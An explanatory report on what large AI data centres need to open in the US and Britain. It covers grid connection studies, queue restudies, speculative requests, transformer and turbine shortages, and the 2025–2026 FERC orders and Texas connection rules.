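# Data centres and the power, grid and water they depend on: regulatory delay and the division of public support

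## What does a data centre need before it can open, and who gives permission?

A data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computers that store, process and send data. Companies have run data centres for decades, but those they now build to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems are much larger and use much more electricity. Each depends on supporting infrastructure: power stations, transmission and distribution networks, and water and sewage works. Other companies usually own that infrastructure, and several public bodies regulate it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025), a guide to US permits for members of Congress, a data centre typically takes less time to build than a new power plant or other electricity infrastructure.

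That difference in speed lies behind most disputes about data centres and permits. Slow officials are sometimes to blame, as developers say, but other delays come from steps that protect people or from a shortage of transformers. To distinguish these causes, this section follows a US data centre project that will draw up to 300 megawatts from start to finish.

### Power, energy and the grid

A megawatt (MW) is a unit of power, the rate at which a site draws electricity. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is a unit of energy, the amount a site uses when it draws one megawatt for one hour. If the example site drew its full 300 MW for all 8,760 hours of the year, it would use about 2.6 million MWh, or 2.6 terawatt-hours (TWh), roughly as much as 250,000 American homes. A real site would use somewhat less because it seldom runs at its maximum.

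Energy mostly determines how much fuel power stations burn, while power determines how large the stations and wires must be. The grid has to meet demand in the busiest hour, even if it comes only once a year. Connection rules therefore use megawatts, while forecasts of national demand are usually given in terawatt-hours.

Computers use roughly half or more of a data centre's electricity, and cooling can take another 38 to 40 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service. Demand tends to stay steady day and night, unlike that of a factory with shifts. But the load of AI servers can repeatedly swing by more than half their rated capacity within a second, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects and projects energy statistics. These swings can cause problems for grid engineers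 even when a site's hourly demand looks steady.

Power stations generate electricity, and transmission lines carry it over long distances at high voltage, which wastes less energy. Substations, which contain transformers and switches, lower the voltage and can isolate a faulty line. Distribution lines then carry the power along streets to homes and businesses. A very large customer, such as a large data centre, connects directly to the transmission network through its own substation.

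The developer of the example site wants firm service, meaning power that the grid must be able to deliver at all times. *Securing grid access*, a briefing on British connections by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes a firm connection as a contractual guarantee without curtailment, meaning that the grid company may not order the customer to draw less power. Under a non-firm connection, it may do so when the system is short of power, when equipment is out of action, or until it has finished reinforcing the network. Blackouts can still happen under firm service, so data centres also keep batteries and diesel generators. Much of the cost and delay of firm service comes from the grid company's obligation to have enough capacity for the worst hour.

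### How much electricity data centres may need

The world's data centres used about 485 TWh in 2025, and in April 2026 the IEA projected that they would use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3 per cent of global electricity demand. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 puts the 2030 figure at about 1,000 TWh. Reaching that level would add as much demand as about 200 copies of the example site running at full power all year. It would take growth of 15 to 16 per cent a year, slightly slower than the 17 per cent of 2025.

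The example site is not especially big by current standards. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the same outlook counts 93 large "AI factories" with a combined projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts (a gigawatt is 1,000 MW). That is an average of about 540 MW each.

Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) specifies that the 1,000 TWh figure comes from the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario, so it depends on what governments have said they will do. Forecasts for single countries vary widely. A 2024 US Department of Energy study, cited by the Congressional Research Service, estimated that American data centres used 176 TWh in 2023 and would use between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028. The gap between the two 2028 figures is nearly a hundred times the example site's annual use.

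PPL, an electric utility in Pennsylvania, reported that data centre developers were interested in over 60 gigawatts of power in its territory, but only 13 gigawatts was in advanced planning. PPL expected to be 6 gigawatts short of generation within five to six years if all 13 gigawatts were built, though nobody knows how much will be.

The IEA's global projection of data centres' electricity use already includes a guess about delay. The IEA considers faster growth before 2030 less likely because of bottlenecks in energy supply and chip-making, but thinks demand could be higher afterwards if investment relieves them. The projection is therefore a poor measure of how much electricity data centres would use if they could connect to the grid quickly. It could also prove too high if investors become less willing to fund AI.

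### From land purchase to first operation

The developer first secures land, often with an option to buy, because a site that cannot get power is worth little to a data centre company. The city or county decides whether its zoning allows the project, and it approves the site plan and the buildings. No single federal permit covers data centres. The Congressional Research Service explains that they normally fall under state and local authority because each occupies a compact site.

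Some sites still need federal approval. In most states, builders need a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers to put fill into a protected wetland, and the state must usually certify that the work will meet water quality rules. Building on federal land requires the consent of the agency that manages it. Federal decisions like these can trigger a review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they act or issue a permit. Developers can avoid most of these requirements by choosing private land without protected wetlands.

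Meanwhile the developer applies for a grid connection. Sites of several hundred megawatts usually connect to the transmission system. The transmission provider generally studies their requests, though the local utility may do so if it owns the connecting equipment. Engineers work out whether the network can carry the extra load and what upgrades it would need first.

In much of the country, a regional grid operator, which runs the transmission system and power market in its region, sets the rules for this. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, oversees those rules. *Large Load Reform*, by Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist, reports that in June 2026 FERC ordered six regional operators, which together serve nearly two-thirds of US electricity load, to show that their terms for large customers were adequate. In December 2025,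 the Congressional Research Service reported that there was no uniform national study process.

The study will probably show a need for network upgrades, meaning new or stronger lines, substations or transformers. The example site needs at least its own substation. It may also need work many miles away, where its demand would overload a line that other customers share. States have most of the authority over where transmission lines go. FERC can approve a line only in areas the Department of Energy has designated, and only where a state cannot or does not approve it. By December 2025, the department had not finalised any such area.

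One data centre rarely justifies a major transmission line, but many together can. A 67-mile, 500-kilovolt line planned in Maryland is partly a response to data centre growth beyond what PJM, the regional grid operator, "originally anticipated". FERC, the federal energy regulator, has a say over transmission charges, but Majkut and colleagues stress that federal power is limited because utilities and state utility commissions decide how households and businesses pay through their retail rates.

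A data centre may not need new generation. If the region has spare power, the developer buys it from the utility. Otherwise, the developer can contract with a particular power station elsewhere on the grid or build one on its own land. States approve most power stations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, and FERC licenses privately owned hydroelectric dams and approves interstate gas pipelines. A new station that feeds the grid also needs its own connection study, so the station and the data centre may wait in separate queues. The station's owner typically has to wait for the study's result before starting construction.

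Water gets less attention at this stage, but it can also stop a project. The developer needs the local water utility, often a city or county department, to confirm that its pipes and treatment works can supply the site and take its waste water. The amount of water needed depends heavily on the cooling method. If the site will discharge polluted water straight into a river rather than a sewer, the operator needs a discharge permit, usually from the state environmental agency acting under the federal Clean Water Act.

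The same agency often handles air permits, which data centres need mainly because of their diesel generators. Virginia has more data centres than any other state, with over 660 in November 2025. That month, its environmental agency listed 184 construction air permits for data centres and 21 active applications, and said the vast majority of permits issued so far were for backup diesel engines. Generators that run only in emergencies usually count as minor sources of pollution, so they fall under a less demanding state programme. A large gas plant on the site would face stricter review.

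Finally, the utility switches on the substation and the operator starts to install servers. The IEA observes that operators fill their buildings gradually and often ask for a bigger connection than they need at first. The example site might open at 50 MW and take years to reach 300 MW, while the grid company reserves the full amount for it.

Britain has fewer layers. The local planning authority decides on the buildings, although ministers can take over a large case. Developers apply to the National Energy System Operator (NESO), a single body for all of Great Britain, if their site connects at transmission voltage (275 kilovolts in England and Wales and 132 in Scotland, according to Slaughter and May). For smaller sites, they apply to the local distribution network company. Ofgem, the national energy regulator, supervises the network companies and the charges they pass on. The regional water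 company arranges supply, and in England the Environment Agency handles permits for large sets of generators. Slaughter and May nonetheless call grid access the greatest single constraint on data centre investment in the country.

### How long each part takes

The times below do not all measure the same thing. The delivery time for a machine, for example, excludes the years before somebody could order it. The figures for the building, the long line and the waterworks are rules of thumb, good enough to rank the steps but not to estimate dates for a particular project.

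| Part | Typical time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre building | 1 to 3 years | Construction, on a site with permission |
| Substation | 2 to 3 years | Delivery of the main transformer alone |
| Grid connection | Up to 7 years in some US regions (Majkut and colleagues) | A developer's wait to bring a large site into service |
| Long transmission line | 4 to 8 years, sometimes well over 10 | Planning, permission and construction |
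| Gas power station | About 5 years | Delivery of a newly ordered turbine |
| Local water main | Months to 2 years | Design and laying of the pipe |
| Reservoir | 10 years or more | First proposal to first supply |

Many of these steps run side by side, so the opening date depends on the slowest chain of steps. Suppose the county takes nine months to rezone the land, the building takes two years, and the grid company needs five years to reinforce a line. With firm service, the site reaches full power in year five, even if the county decides in three months instead. The faster decision would bring the opening forward only if something on the slowest chain had to wait for the county, for example if the grid company refused to start work until the developer had zoning approval. Claims that a reform "saves" months therefore need checking, because a faster permit does not always lead to an earlier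 opening.

### A test for regulatory inefficiency

A slow rule can still be a good one. The extra time is regulatory inefficiency if officials or grid companies could shorten the procedure without losing the protection it provides, and without assuming that scarce equipment is available.

The delay caused by Britain's old queue for grid connections fairly clearly added very little safety. Grid companies used to connect projects in the order in which they applied, so a speculative scheme that applied early could be ahead of one that was ready to build. The engineering study keeps the network safe whatever the order. Britain is now moving to a system that favours projects that are ready and that fit national plans. The change has a drawback, because order of arrival is hard to manipulate, while "need" leaves room for official judgement.

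An air permit for backup generators is a protective procedure. It lets a state agency limit diesel exhaust before the generators are installed near homes. Abolishing it would save the developer money but expose neighbours to more pollution. Protective procedures can still include unnecessary work, which can be removed without losing the protection. For example, the Army Corps of Engineers speeds up routine cases by authorising most power line crossings of streams and wetlands under a general permit with standard conditions, and keeps individual review for projects that might do significant damage.

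Gas turbines are in short supply. Orders for them rose by 70 per cent in 2025, according to the IEA. Even if every state approved gas plants within a week, buyers would still have to wait for manufacturers to deliver the turbines, and the extra approvals might lengthen that wait.

In practice, the causes of delay are mixed and hard to separate. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, the source of the best-known global estimate, reports that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are stuck in connection queues worldwide. It estimates that better use of existing grids could let up to 1,600 gigawatts of them, almost two-thirds, connect in the near term. These figures don't show how much of data centres' delay is due to red tape, because they also cover wind farms, solar farms and batteries, and because the remedies include new grid technology as well as new rules.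 Another remedy is more flexible connections, under which a customer may connect sooner by accepting less than firm service. That may be worthwhile, but because the customer gives up some service in exchange, not all the time saved can be counted as inefficiency.

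## Why does a grid connection take years?

Before a grid company promises firm service to a data centre, its engineers must check whether the network could still carry the load if a nearby line or transformer failed. If it couldn't, someone has to pay for, order and install the missing equipment. Much of the wait comes from this building work, although developers complain most about the studies and contracts.

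The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, has published an unusually clear account of the procedure. Its *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) sets out the steps for any site with a peak demand of 75 MW or more. Texas has since started to study requests in groups instead of one at a time, but engineers are still trying to answer the same questions.

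### From application to switch-on

The developer applies to the company that owns the local transmission lines, pays a fee, and states the site's peak demand and opening date. Since December 2025, the developer has also had to supply a schedule showing each step in the growth of demand. The transmission company, ERCOT and the owners of neighbouring networks then agree on which part of the grid to model and which other proposed loads to treat as already existing.

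The transmission company starts with a steady-state study, also known as a load-flow study. A computer model calculates how much power would flow along each line, and what the voltage would be at each substation, once the new site is running. Engineers then remove one piece of equipment at a time from the model and run it again. Suppose two lines that can each carry 500 MW feed an area where existing customers draw 400 MW at peak. A 300 MW data centre would bring the total to 700 MW, or 350 MW per line, which is within each line's limit. But if one line failed, the other would have to carry all 700 MW and would overheat. The area therefore has room for only 100 MW more with firm service, although the two lines together have 600 MW of unused capacity at peak.

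A steady-state study models a network that has settled, while a stability study simulates the first seconds after a fault, when voltage dips and generators speed up or slow down. Data centres add to the risk in those seconds because their equipment tends to disconnect when the voltage drops. On 22 July 2026, a fault on a single 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia disconnected about 3,800 MW of data centre load from the grid (Utility Dive, 2026). Demand across the whole PJM region fell by 3.8 per cent, and PJM needed nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within limits. Two similar events, in 2024 and 2025, involved about 1,500 MW each. Skipping the stability study would save time, but the grid company would discover such behaviour only after the site had opened.

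Engineers use a short-circuit study to check that circuit breakers can interrupt the current that rushes towards a fault, since new lines and transformers can increase that current. Texas made this study compulsory in December 2025. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, had already recommended steady-state, dynamic and short-circuit models for large loads, according to Orrick's *FERC Grapples With Surging Reliability and Interconnection Demands From Data Centers* (2025). Some Texas sites also need a study of subsynchronous oscillation, in which energy swings back and forth between parts of the system and can damage generators. This study can run alongside later steps but has to finish before the site switches on.

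The studies identify the network upgrades needed and how much load the grid can serve by the date the developer asked for. In the two-line example, the data centre might get 100 MW at once and the other 200 MW after the grid company has built a third line. The developer then decides whether to sign the agreement. The transmission company generally starts building only when it has a signed agreement, financial security and the developer's notice to proceed. This protects other customers from paying for a line to a data centre that is never built, but most of the ordering and construction has to wait until the studies are finished.

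Before the site draws power, ERCOT adds it to the model its control room uses, checks that live measurements are arriving, and completes a quarterly stability assessment. The site also needs written approval for any later increase in demand that depends on an upgrade.

| Stage in Texas | Time |
|---|---|
| Application and scope of study | Varies |
| Studies | 9 months planned for the first group of projects |
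| ERCOT's review of the draft report | 10 working days, or 30 if extended |
| ERCOT's review of the final report | 10 working days |
| Agreements, security and notice to proceed | Up to 180 days before the project risks cancellation |
| Procurement and construction | Usually years, depending on the upgrades |
| Approval to switch on | Varies, with a stability assessment each quarter |

These limits allow ERCOT at most eight weeks for its own reviews. In practice, the reviews had taken anywhere from a few days to many weeks, partly because ERCOT had to wait for transmission companies to answer its questions.

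Times elsewhere are harder to compare. In October 2025 the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, proposed a 90-day limit for studying a large load together with the power station meant to supply it. The US Department of Energy suggested 60 days for loads that agree to curtailment. Both figures cover only the studies, whereas the wait of up to seven years in some regions runs until the site is in service. Majkut and colleagues found that at least two of the six regional operators under FERC's orders still used general-purpose study procedures that can't handle the current volume of requests.

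### How one withdrawal upsets several studies

Every connection study has to assume which other nearby projects will be built. Suppose a substation area has 600 MW of spare capacity, and five developers, A to E, each ask for 300 MW, in that order. The grid company can add 500 MW with a new transformer for $30 million, and another 500 MW with a new line for $150 million (both costs are invented). It studies the requests one at a time, and the developer whose request makes an upgrade necessary pays for it.

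A and B use up the spare 600 MW. C brings the total to 900 MW and needs the transformer, which raises the limit to 1,100 MW. D brings the total to 1,200 MW and needs the line, which raises the limit to 1,600 MW. E fits under that limit and pays nothing. Then A withdraws.

| Applicant | Result before A withdraws | Result after A withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| B | Fits, no upgrade | Fits, no upgrade |
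| C | Transformer, $30 million | Fits, no upgrade |
| D | Line, $150 million | Transformer, $30 million |
| E | Fits, no upgrade | Line, $150 million |

Three of the four remaining studies are now wrong. If each takes six months to redo and depends on the result of the one before, E waits another 18 months. E also faces a $150 million bill it had not expected. If E leaves as a result, B, C and D need 900 MW in total, and nobody needs the line.

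With only A gone, the grid company still has to build both the transformer and the line, because the other four sites need 1,200 MW. The withdrawal changed only who had to wait for which upgrade and pay for it. If the grid company had studied the five requests together and split the cost equally, A's withdrawal would have raised each remaining developer's share from $36 million to $45 million without changing the construction plan.

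Real restudies happen for much the same reason, though a new project can cause one as easily as a withdrawal. Many Texas requests are for 1,000 MW or more, so leaving a single project out of a neighbour's study can change the result considerably. ERCOT (2026) attributes its move to group studies to the resulting "costly restudies". *Large Load Development*, by the regional reliability monitor Texas RE, adds that the old method left developers unsure where their requests stood.

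Engineers can't avoid the problem just by choosing more carefully which neighbouring projects to include in a study. If they include every proposal, the model shows overloads that will never happen, and the developer is billed for needless upgrades. But if they include only the firmest projects, others become firm later and invalidate the finished study. Since Texas tightened its rules in December 2025, studies there have had to include a neighbouring project only after it has completed its full set of studies, signed its agreements and paid its security. Under the earlier rules, a stand-alone site needed only an approved steady-state study and a signed agreement.

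Developers cause some restudies themselves. A developer that changes its connection point, brings its opening date well forward or installs different control systems may need new studies, because the grid company based the earlier ones on the original plans.

### Why developers ask for more power than they will use

A group study still gives poor results if developers don't intend to build most of the projects in it, and they have good reasons to file requests they don't expect to use. Suppose a company wants one 300 MW data centre and has found five suitable sites, each with a 30 per cent chance of getting power within three years. If it applies at all five instead of one, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one site gets power in time rises from 30 per cent to 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. Even at $100,000 an application, the extra four cost $400,000, a small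 sum compared with the billions that a data centre of this size costs. The grid companies then receive 1,500 MW of requests for 300 MW of demand.

A single data centre project can lead to several connection requests even if no company files twice. A cloud computing firm may invite several developers to offer it a building, and each must show that power is available. Landowners also have a reason to apply, since a plot with a place in the connection queue is worth more than one without. When a place is cheap and the wait is long, applying early makes sense even for someone who is unsure of building, so these requests are not necessarily dishonest.

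Ohio offers some evidence of how developers respond when a place in the connection queue costs more. In July 2025 American Electric Power's (AEP's) Ohio utility began to charge between $10,000 and $100,000 to study a large load. New terms that took effect that month also oblige data centres to pay for most of the capacity they reserve, which costs far more than the study. AEP says its forecast of large loads then fell from 30 GW to 13 GW. The study fee would hardly deter a developer with land, money and a customer, so much of the missing 17 GW was probably never close to construction. But nobody has separated the fee's effect from that of the capacity terms, and some developers may have taken real projects to other states. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association says AEP is still inflating its forecast.

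The Texas queue shows how large the excess might be. ERCOT (2026) told the state Senate in July that about 474 GW of large loads were seeking connection as of June, roughly 90 per cent of them data centres. ERCOT's highest recorded demand is 91.1 GW, reached on 22 July (US Energy Information Administration, *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record*, 2026). The connection requests total 5.2 times that record.

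ERCOT's large-load queue has also grown quickly. It rose from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. Billo's (2026) *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* to ERCOT's board reported about 410 GW by April 2026, after 198 new requests in three months. Some of the later growth may come from a change in counting. Until December 2025, the process covered only sites that planned to connect within two years, and the new rules removed that limit.

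Actual demand will probably be much smaller than the queue. By November 2025, only 5.3 GW of the large loads that ERCOT had tracked since 2022 had switched on, about 2 per cent of the total. Most of the rest did not yet have a completed study. When ERCOT asked for documents from projects that wanted to join its first group study, developers submitted them for about 205 GW, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026), less than half of the 474 GW in the June queue. Some of the other 269 GW may be genuine projects that were at too early a stage to qualify, but the queue total is still a poor guide to how many power lines Texas needs.

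Some requests are backed by signed agreements, so they shouldn't all be dismissed. PPL, the Pennsylvania utility, had electric service agreements covering about 20.7 GW of potential data centre load by August 2026, according to Utility Dive. A signed agreement is better evidence than an enquiry that a data centre will be built, although a company may still cancel the agreement if the penalty is small enough.

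### Power stations wait in a queue of their own

Data centres need enough generation as well as power lines, and the connection studies for new power stations raise many of the same problems as those for data centres. Engineers have to guess which other stations will open. Projects withdraw when they see the cost of upgrades, and the remaining applicants may then need new studies.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, used data from grid operators to count about 2,300 GW of proposed power stations and batteries in the country's connection queues at the end of 2024. Most will never operate. Of the capacity that entered the queues between 2000 and 2019, about 13 per cent was running by the end of 2024, and developers had withdrawn more than three-quarters. Stations that opened in recent years typically took over four years from application to operation, compared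 with less than two years for those that opened between 2000 and 2007.

Texas had 452 GW of generation in its connection queue in late May 2026, compared with 438 GW of requests from large loads, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*. If Texas built 13 per cent of the queued generation, in line with the national record, it would gain only about 59 GW. Much of that would be solar farms and batteries, which can't run at full power all day as data centres do.

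The consultancy Ascend Analytics expects that more than 80 per cent of the new large loads seeking connection in Texas will have no matching generation online by 2030 (Wilden, 2026, *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*). The share is this high partly because many requests are speculative. Still, Texas added only about 23 GW of generation between 2024 and 2025, according to Latitude Media, even though it builds power stations faster than most states. Even if four-fifths of the queue were speculative, the remaining requests would total about 95 GW, more than the state's record peak demand.

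Studying the two queues separately can also overstate the need for grid reinforcement. A data centre next to a new gas plant may use most of the plant's output and put little strain on distant lines. If the grid company studies each project alone, it may conclude that those lines need reinforcement to carry the plant's power away or to bring power to the data centre. SPP's joint study is designed to avoid this. Majkut and colleagues found that two of the six operators, those in New England and New York, had no comparable procedure for generation that serves a large load nearby.

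### Transformers, turbines and skilled workers

Once the contracts are signed, the equipment has to be ordered. Large power transformers are custom-built and can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and few factories make them. In mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that they took about 128 weeks to deliver on average, or two and a half years, and that their price was 77 per cent above its 2019 level. Switchgear, the equipment that isolates parts of the network, is also scarce, and high-voltage circuit breakers commonly take two years or more to arrive.

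Gas turbines take about five years to arrive. The cost of a complete gas plant has roughly doubled since the early 2020s, to $2,000 or more per kilowatt, so a plant for a 300 MW data centre would cost at least $600 million. Subsidies don't necessarily help if the turbine factories are full. Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*, a digest of the Latitude Media article, reports that about 35 per cent of the gas projects proposed to a $9 billion Texas fund had withdrawn, with turbine shortages among the reasons. Developers still applied to connect 17 new gas plants in Texas within 60 days in the spring of 2026, but they don't need a turbine to apply.

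Some manufacturers are building more factories, but they have to judge how much of the demand will last, and speculative connection requests make that harder. A transformer maker that expands to serve a 474 GW queue could go bankrupt if only a tenth of that demand materialises, but if it doesn't expand, real customers are left waiting.

Grid connections also depend on skilled labour, which is harder to measure. A line worker's apprenticeship in the United States takes about four years, and experienced crews can't work on a new substation while they are repairing storm damage. Grid companies also need engineers who can build and check stability models. A shortage of these engineers looks to applicants like slow paperwork, but a stricter deadline won't help unless the company can hire more people, automate some of the work or cut the number of studies.

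### How much of the wait is paperwork?

The available figures allow only a rough estimate. ERCOT's original timetable for its first group of projects ran about 15 months, from the filing of documents in July 2026 to a final transmission plan in autumn 2027. Suppose a better procedure took six months: three for studies, as in SPP's proposal, and three for contracts. Suppose also that a typical restudy adds six months, that a substation takes three years to procure and build, and that a long line takes six years.

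| Project | Present wait | Wait with faster procedure | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New substation, no restudy | 51 months | 42 months | 18 per cent |
| New substation, two restudies | 63 months | 42 months | 33 per cent |
| Long line, no restudy | 87 months | 78 months | 10 per cent |
| Long line, two restudies | 99 months | 78 months | 21 per cent |

On these assumptions, faster procedure cuts the wait by between a tenth and a third. In the worst cases, most of the saving comes from avoiding restudies. The construction times include the time needed to get permits for the line, which other reforms might shorten. The saving would be smaller if the region also lacked generating capacity, since the data centre might then have to wait for a gas turbine whatever the grid company did. It would be larger where the grid already had spare capacity and the equipment was in stock.

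Seventeen large loads in Texas, mostly data centres, have passed every ERCOT check except the approval to switch on. Together they would eventually draw 6.6 GW. On 3 August 2026 the governor, Greg Abbott, called for a halt to new data centre connections until the state had answers about their use of energy, water and public funds. Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026) reports that ERCOT planned to deliver its audit by 10 December and said that the group study would miss its April 2027 deadline. The added delay for the 17 projects comes from the audit, not from a shortage of transformers. The audit may find problems that the engineering studies were not designed to detect, such as strain on local water supplies, but the state could have asked about those while the studies were under way.

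## What have US regulators changed in the connection rules?

The reforms of 2025 and 2026 mostly deal with connection studies, the order of the queue and what a place in it costs, because regulators can't make transformers arrive sooner. Texas has a new law, a new connection rule and group studies. In most other states, the outcome also depends on an unresolved dispute over how much authority the federal government has over connections.

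### Who has authority over a data centre's connection

Under the Federal Power Act, FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales of electricity. States regulate retail sales, local distribution and the siting of power stations. FERC also sets the terms on which power stations connect to transmission lines, and has had national rules for this since 2003. Factories, refineries and data centres have traditionally counted as retail customers under state authority. Wilson and Li (2026), in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*, argue that this division suited a time when demand grew predictably and large customers rarely dealt directly with power stations.

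Leaving connection rules to states and utilities works less well for a 300 MW data centre than for smaller customers. It connects directly to a transmission line, and the cost of strengthening the network for it goes into transmission rates that FERC must approve. A gas plant at the same substation would apply under federal rules, while the data centre next door would apply under state rules or the utility's own practice. But the data centre still buys its power at retail. If FERC decided how it connects, states could lose some control over who serves it, where it is built and what other customers pay.

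In 2002 the Supreme Court upheld FERC's authority over transmission that retail customers buy separately from their electricity. In many states, though, the utility sells transmission and electricity together, and FERC has generally left regulation of those sales to the states.

Texas mostly avoids the dispute because ERCOT's grid lies within the state and has only limited links to its neighbours. FERC therefore does not regulate its transmission rates, and the state can write its own connection rules.

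### From the Energy Department's proposal to FERC's orders

On 23 October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright formally asked FERC to consider national rules for loads of 20 MW or more that connect directly to interstate transmission. The proposal contained fourteen principles. According to the law firm White & Case's guide, *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, they included standard study deposits, joint studies of loads and power stations, and charging new customers for all the network upgrades they need. Texas RE (2026) lists others, such as giving large customers the same right as power station owners to build their own connection equipment.

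Wright argued that connecting a large customer is as much a part of transmission service as connecting a power station, and that it directly affects wholesale prices. State regulators objected that they could lose authority. FERC received more than 3,500 pages of comments from nearly 175 parties. Many lawyers expected it to propose a single national rule.

On 18 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued six show-cause orders, one for each regional grid operator under its authority. Each order requires the operator to explain why its existing terms are lawful or to propose new ones. The orders cover new commercial and industrial sites with a peak demand of 50 MW or more that connect at above 69 kilovolts, a definition FERC took from the Southwest Power Pool (SPP).

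The orders cover five matters:

- **Applications and studies.** FERC wants clear procedures for large loads, studies of no more than 60 to 90 days, and tests of readiness that get stricter as a project advances. Applicants would have to disclose similar requests they have pending.
- **Costs.** Customers would commit money towards the upgrades they need, and operators would publish estimates of those costs.
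- **Co-location.** Operators need terms for data centres that share a site with a power station. PJM's order omits this because FERC is dealing with it in a separate case.
- **Flexible service.** Operators should offer new kinds of transmission service to customers that can limit their demand when the grid is short.
- **Nearby generation.** Power stations that serve a large load no more than two substations away should get a faster study.

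FERC also asked whether operators should have to consider alternatives to a new line even when nobody requests them. Such a requirement could reduce construction as well as paperwork. One alternative is dynamic line ratings, which raise a line's limit when cool or windy weather lets it carry more power safely. In the earlier two-line example, raising each line's limit from 500 to 550 MW would increase the room for firm service from 100 to 150 MW. But dynamic ratings help least on hot, still afternoons, which firm service must also cover, so devices that redirect power onto less crowded lines may be more useful to a data centre.

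### Why FERC chose orders instead of a national rule

FERC said the six regions differ too much in their markets, geography and progress for a single solution to be efficient. Speed was probably another reason. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, notes that a proposed rule typically takes a long time to finalise. Wilson and Li add that orders limited to companies FERC already regulates are easier to defend against state challenges.

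FERC says it has claimed no new power over connections. Someone, usually the local utility, has to buy transmission service for the data centre, and FERC regulates that purchase. FERC reasons that its authority over the purchase also covers the study before it and the upgrade costs after it. This may come close to regulating the connection itself, since a data centre can't open if its utility can't get the service. Wilson and Li call the orders FERC's clearest statement yet of its authority over large-load connections, while White & Case emphasise how much FERC left to the states. Commissioner Chang, who supported the orders, invited state regulators to object if they thought FERC had gone too far.

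The approach also has legal weaknesses. FERC must find that an operator's existing terms are unjust and unreasonable before it can impose new ones under the section of the Federal Power Act it used. Most of its evidence came from the national consultation, and White & Case doubt whether a court would accept that as proof against a particular operator. Companies active in several regions also have to follow six cases at once.

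The orders did not change any connection terms by themselves, as Foley & Lardner notes in *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. But Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*, reports that Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC will dictate solutions if the operators fail to act. LaCerte said this "not as a threat, but as a statement of duty".

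### What the regional operators had to answer

The operators had 30 days to report how they would secure enough generation for new large loads, and 60 days, until 17 August, to defend or revise their terms. They could ask FERC to pause parts of the case for up to 90 days if they were already preparing changes. The operators started from very different positions, which Wilson and Li summarised at the end of June.

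| Operator | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| SPP (central states) | Large-load study rules already approved, but no clear terms for co-location |
| PJM (mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest) | Co-location terms filed in a separate case; no specific study rules for large loads, though its board had announced plans |
| MISO (Midwest and parts of the South) | Had acknowledged that its terms were neither consistent nor transparent for large loads; no filing dates |
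| NYISO (New York) | Expected to file large-load terms by December 2026 and co-location terms in 2027 |
| CAISO (most of California) | Left studies to the companies that own the transmission lines, each with its own requirements |
| ISO New England | No express terms for large loads, and few data centre proposals so far |

New rules could arrive well after the 60-day deadline. New York's grid operator planned to file its main changes about four months after it, and FERC would then have to review them. MISO had not said when it would file anything, although data centre capacity in its region had grown by 43 per cent a year since 2020, the fastest rate of the six regions.

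### Texas Senate Bill 6 and the new connection rule

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, in force since June 2025, requires the state's Public Utility Commission to write connection standards for sites above 75 MW, or above a lower threshold if the commission thinks one is necessary. Developers must show that they own or lease the site, or have some other legal right to it. They must also pay at least $100,000 for the first study and offer security for the transmission equipment built for them.

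Developers must also tell the utility about any similar request in Texas that could lead them to change, delay or withdraw this one. They can withhold commercially sensitive details, and the utility may share the disclosure only with the commission and ERCOT. A utility that learns of four alternative sites, as well as the one requested, can warn planners not to count the same data centre five times. The duty covers only requests in Texas, so a developer choosing between a site there and one in Ohio does not have to disclose the Ohio request.

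The commission published a draft of the detailed rule in March 2026 and adopted a softer version on 18 September (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). The figures below come from *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (Novaknown, 2026), a news article that openly criticises the changes.

| Term | March draft | September rule |
|---|---|---|
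| Non-refundable fee for contracted capacity | $50,000 per MW | None |
| First study fee | Varied with the size of the project | $100,000 for every project |
| Lateness before the utility must report unused capacity | 6 months | 24 months |
| Security after the capacity is released | 20 per cent to the customer, the rest to unpaid bills and then to the utility's network costs | All of it to the customer, after unpaid bills |

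The draft fee for the 300 MW example site would have been $15 million, which is small compared with the cost of the data centre and would hardly have stopped a serious project. But a developer that contracted for 300 MW at each of five sites, intending to build only one, would have paid $75 million, whereas the first studies for all five cost $500,000 under the final rule.

The remaining security is a weaker deterrent than a fee because a developer that withdraws can get much of it back. Suppose the developer posts $15 million in security and borrows the money at 8 per cent (both figures are invented). Holding its place for two years then costs $2.4 million in interest, plus whatever the utility has already spent on the project. That might still deter a landowner with no customer, but not a large technology company that wants to keep its options open.

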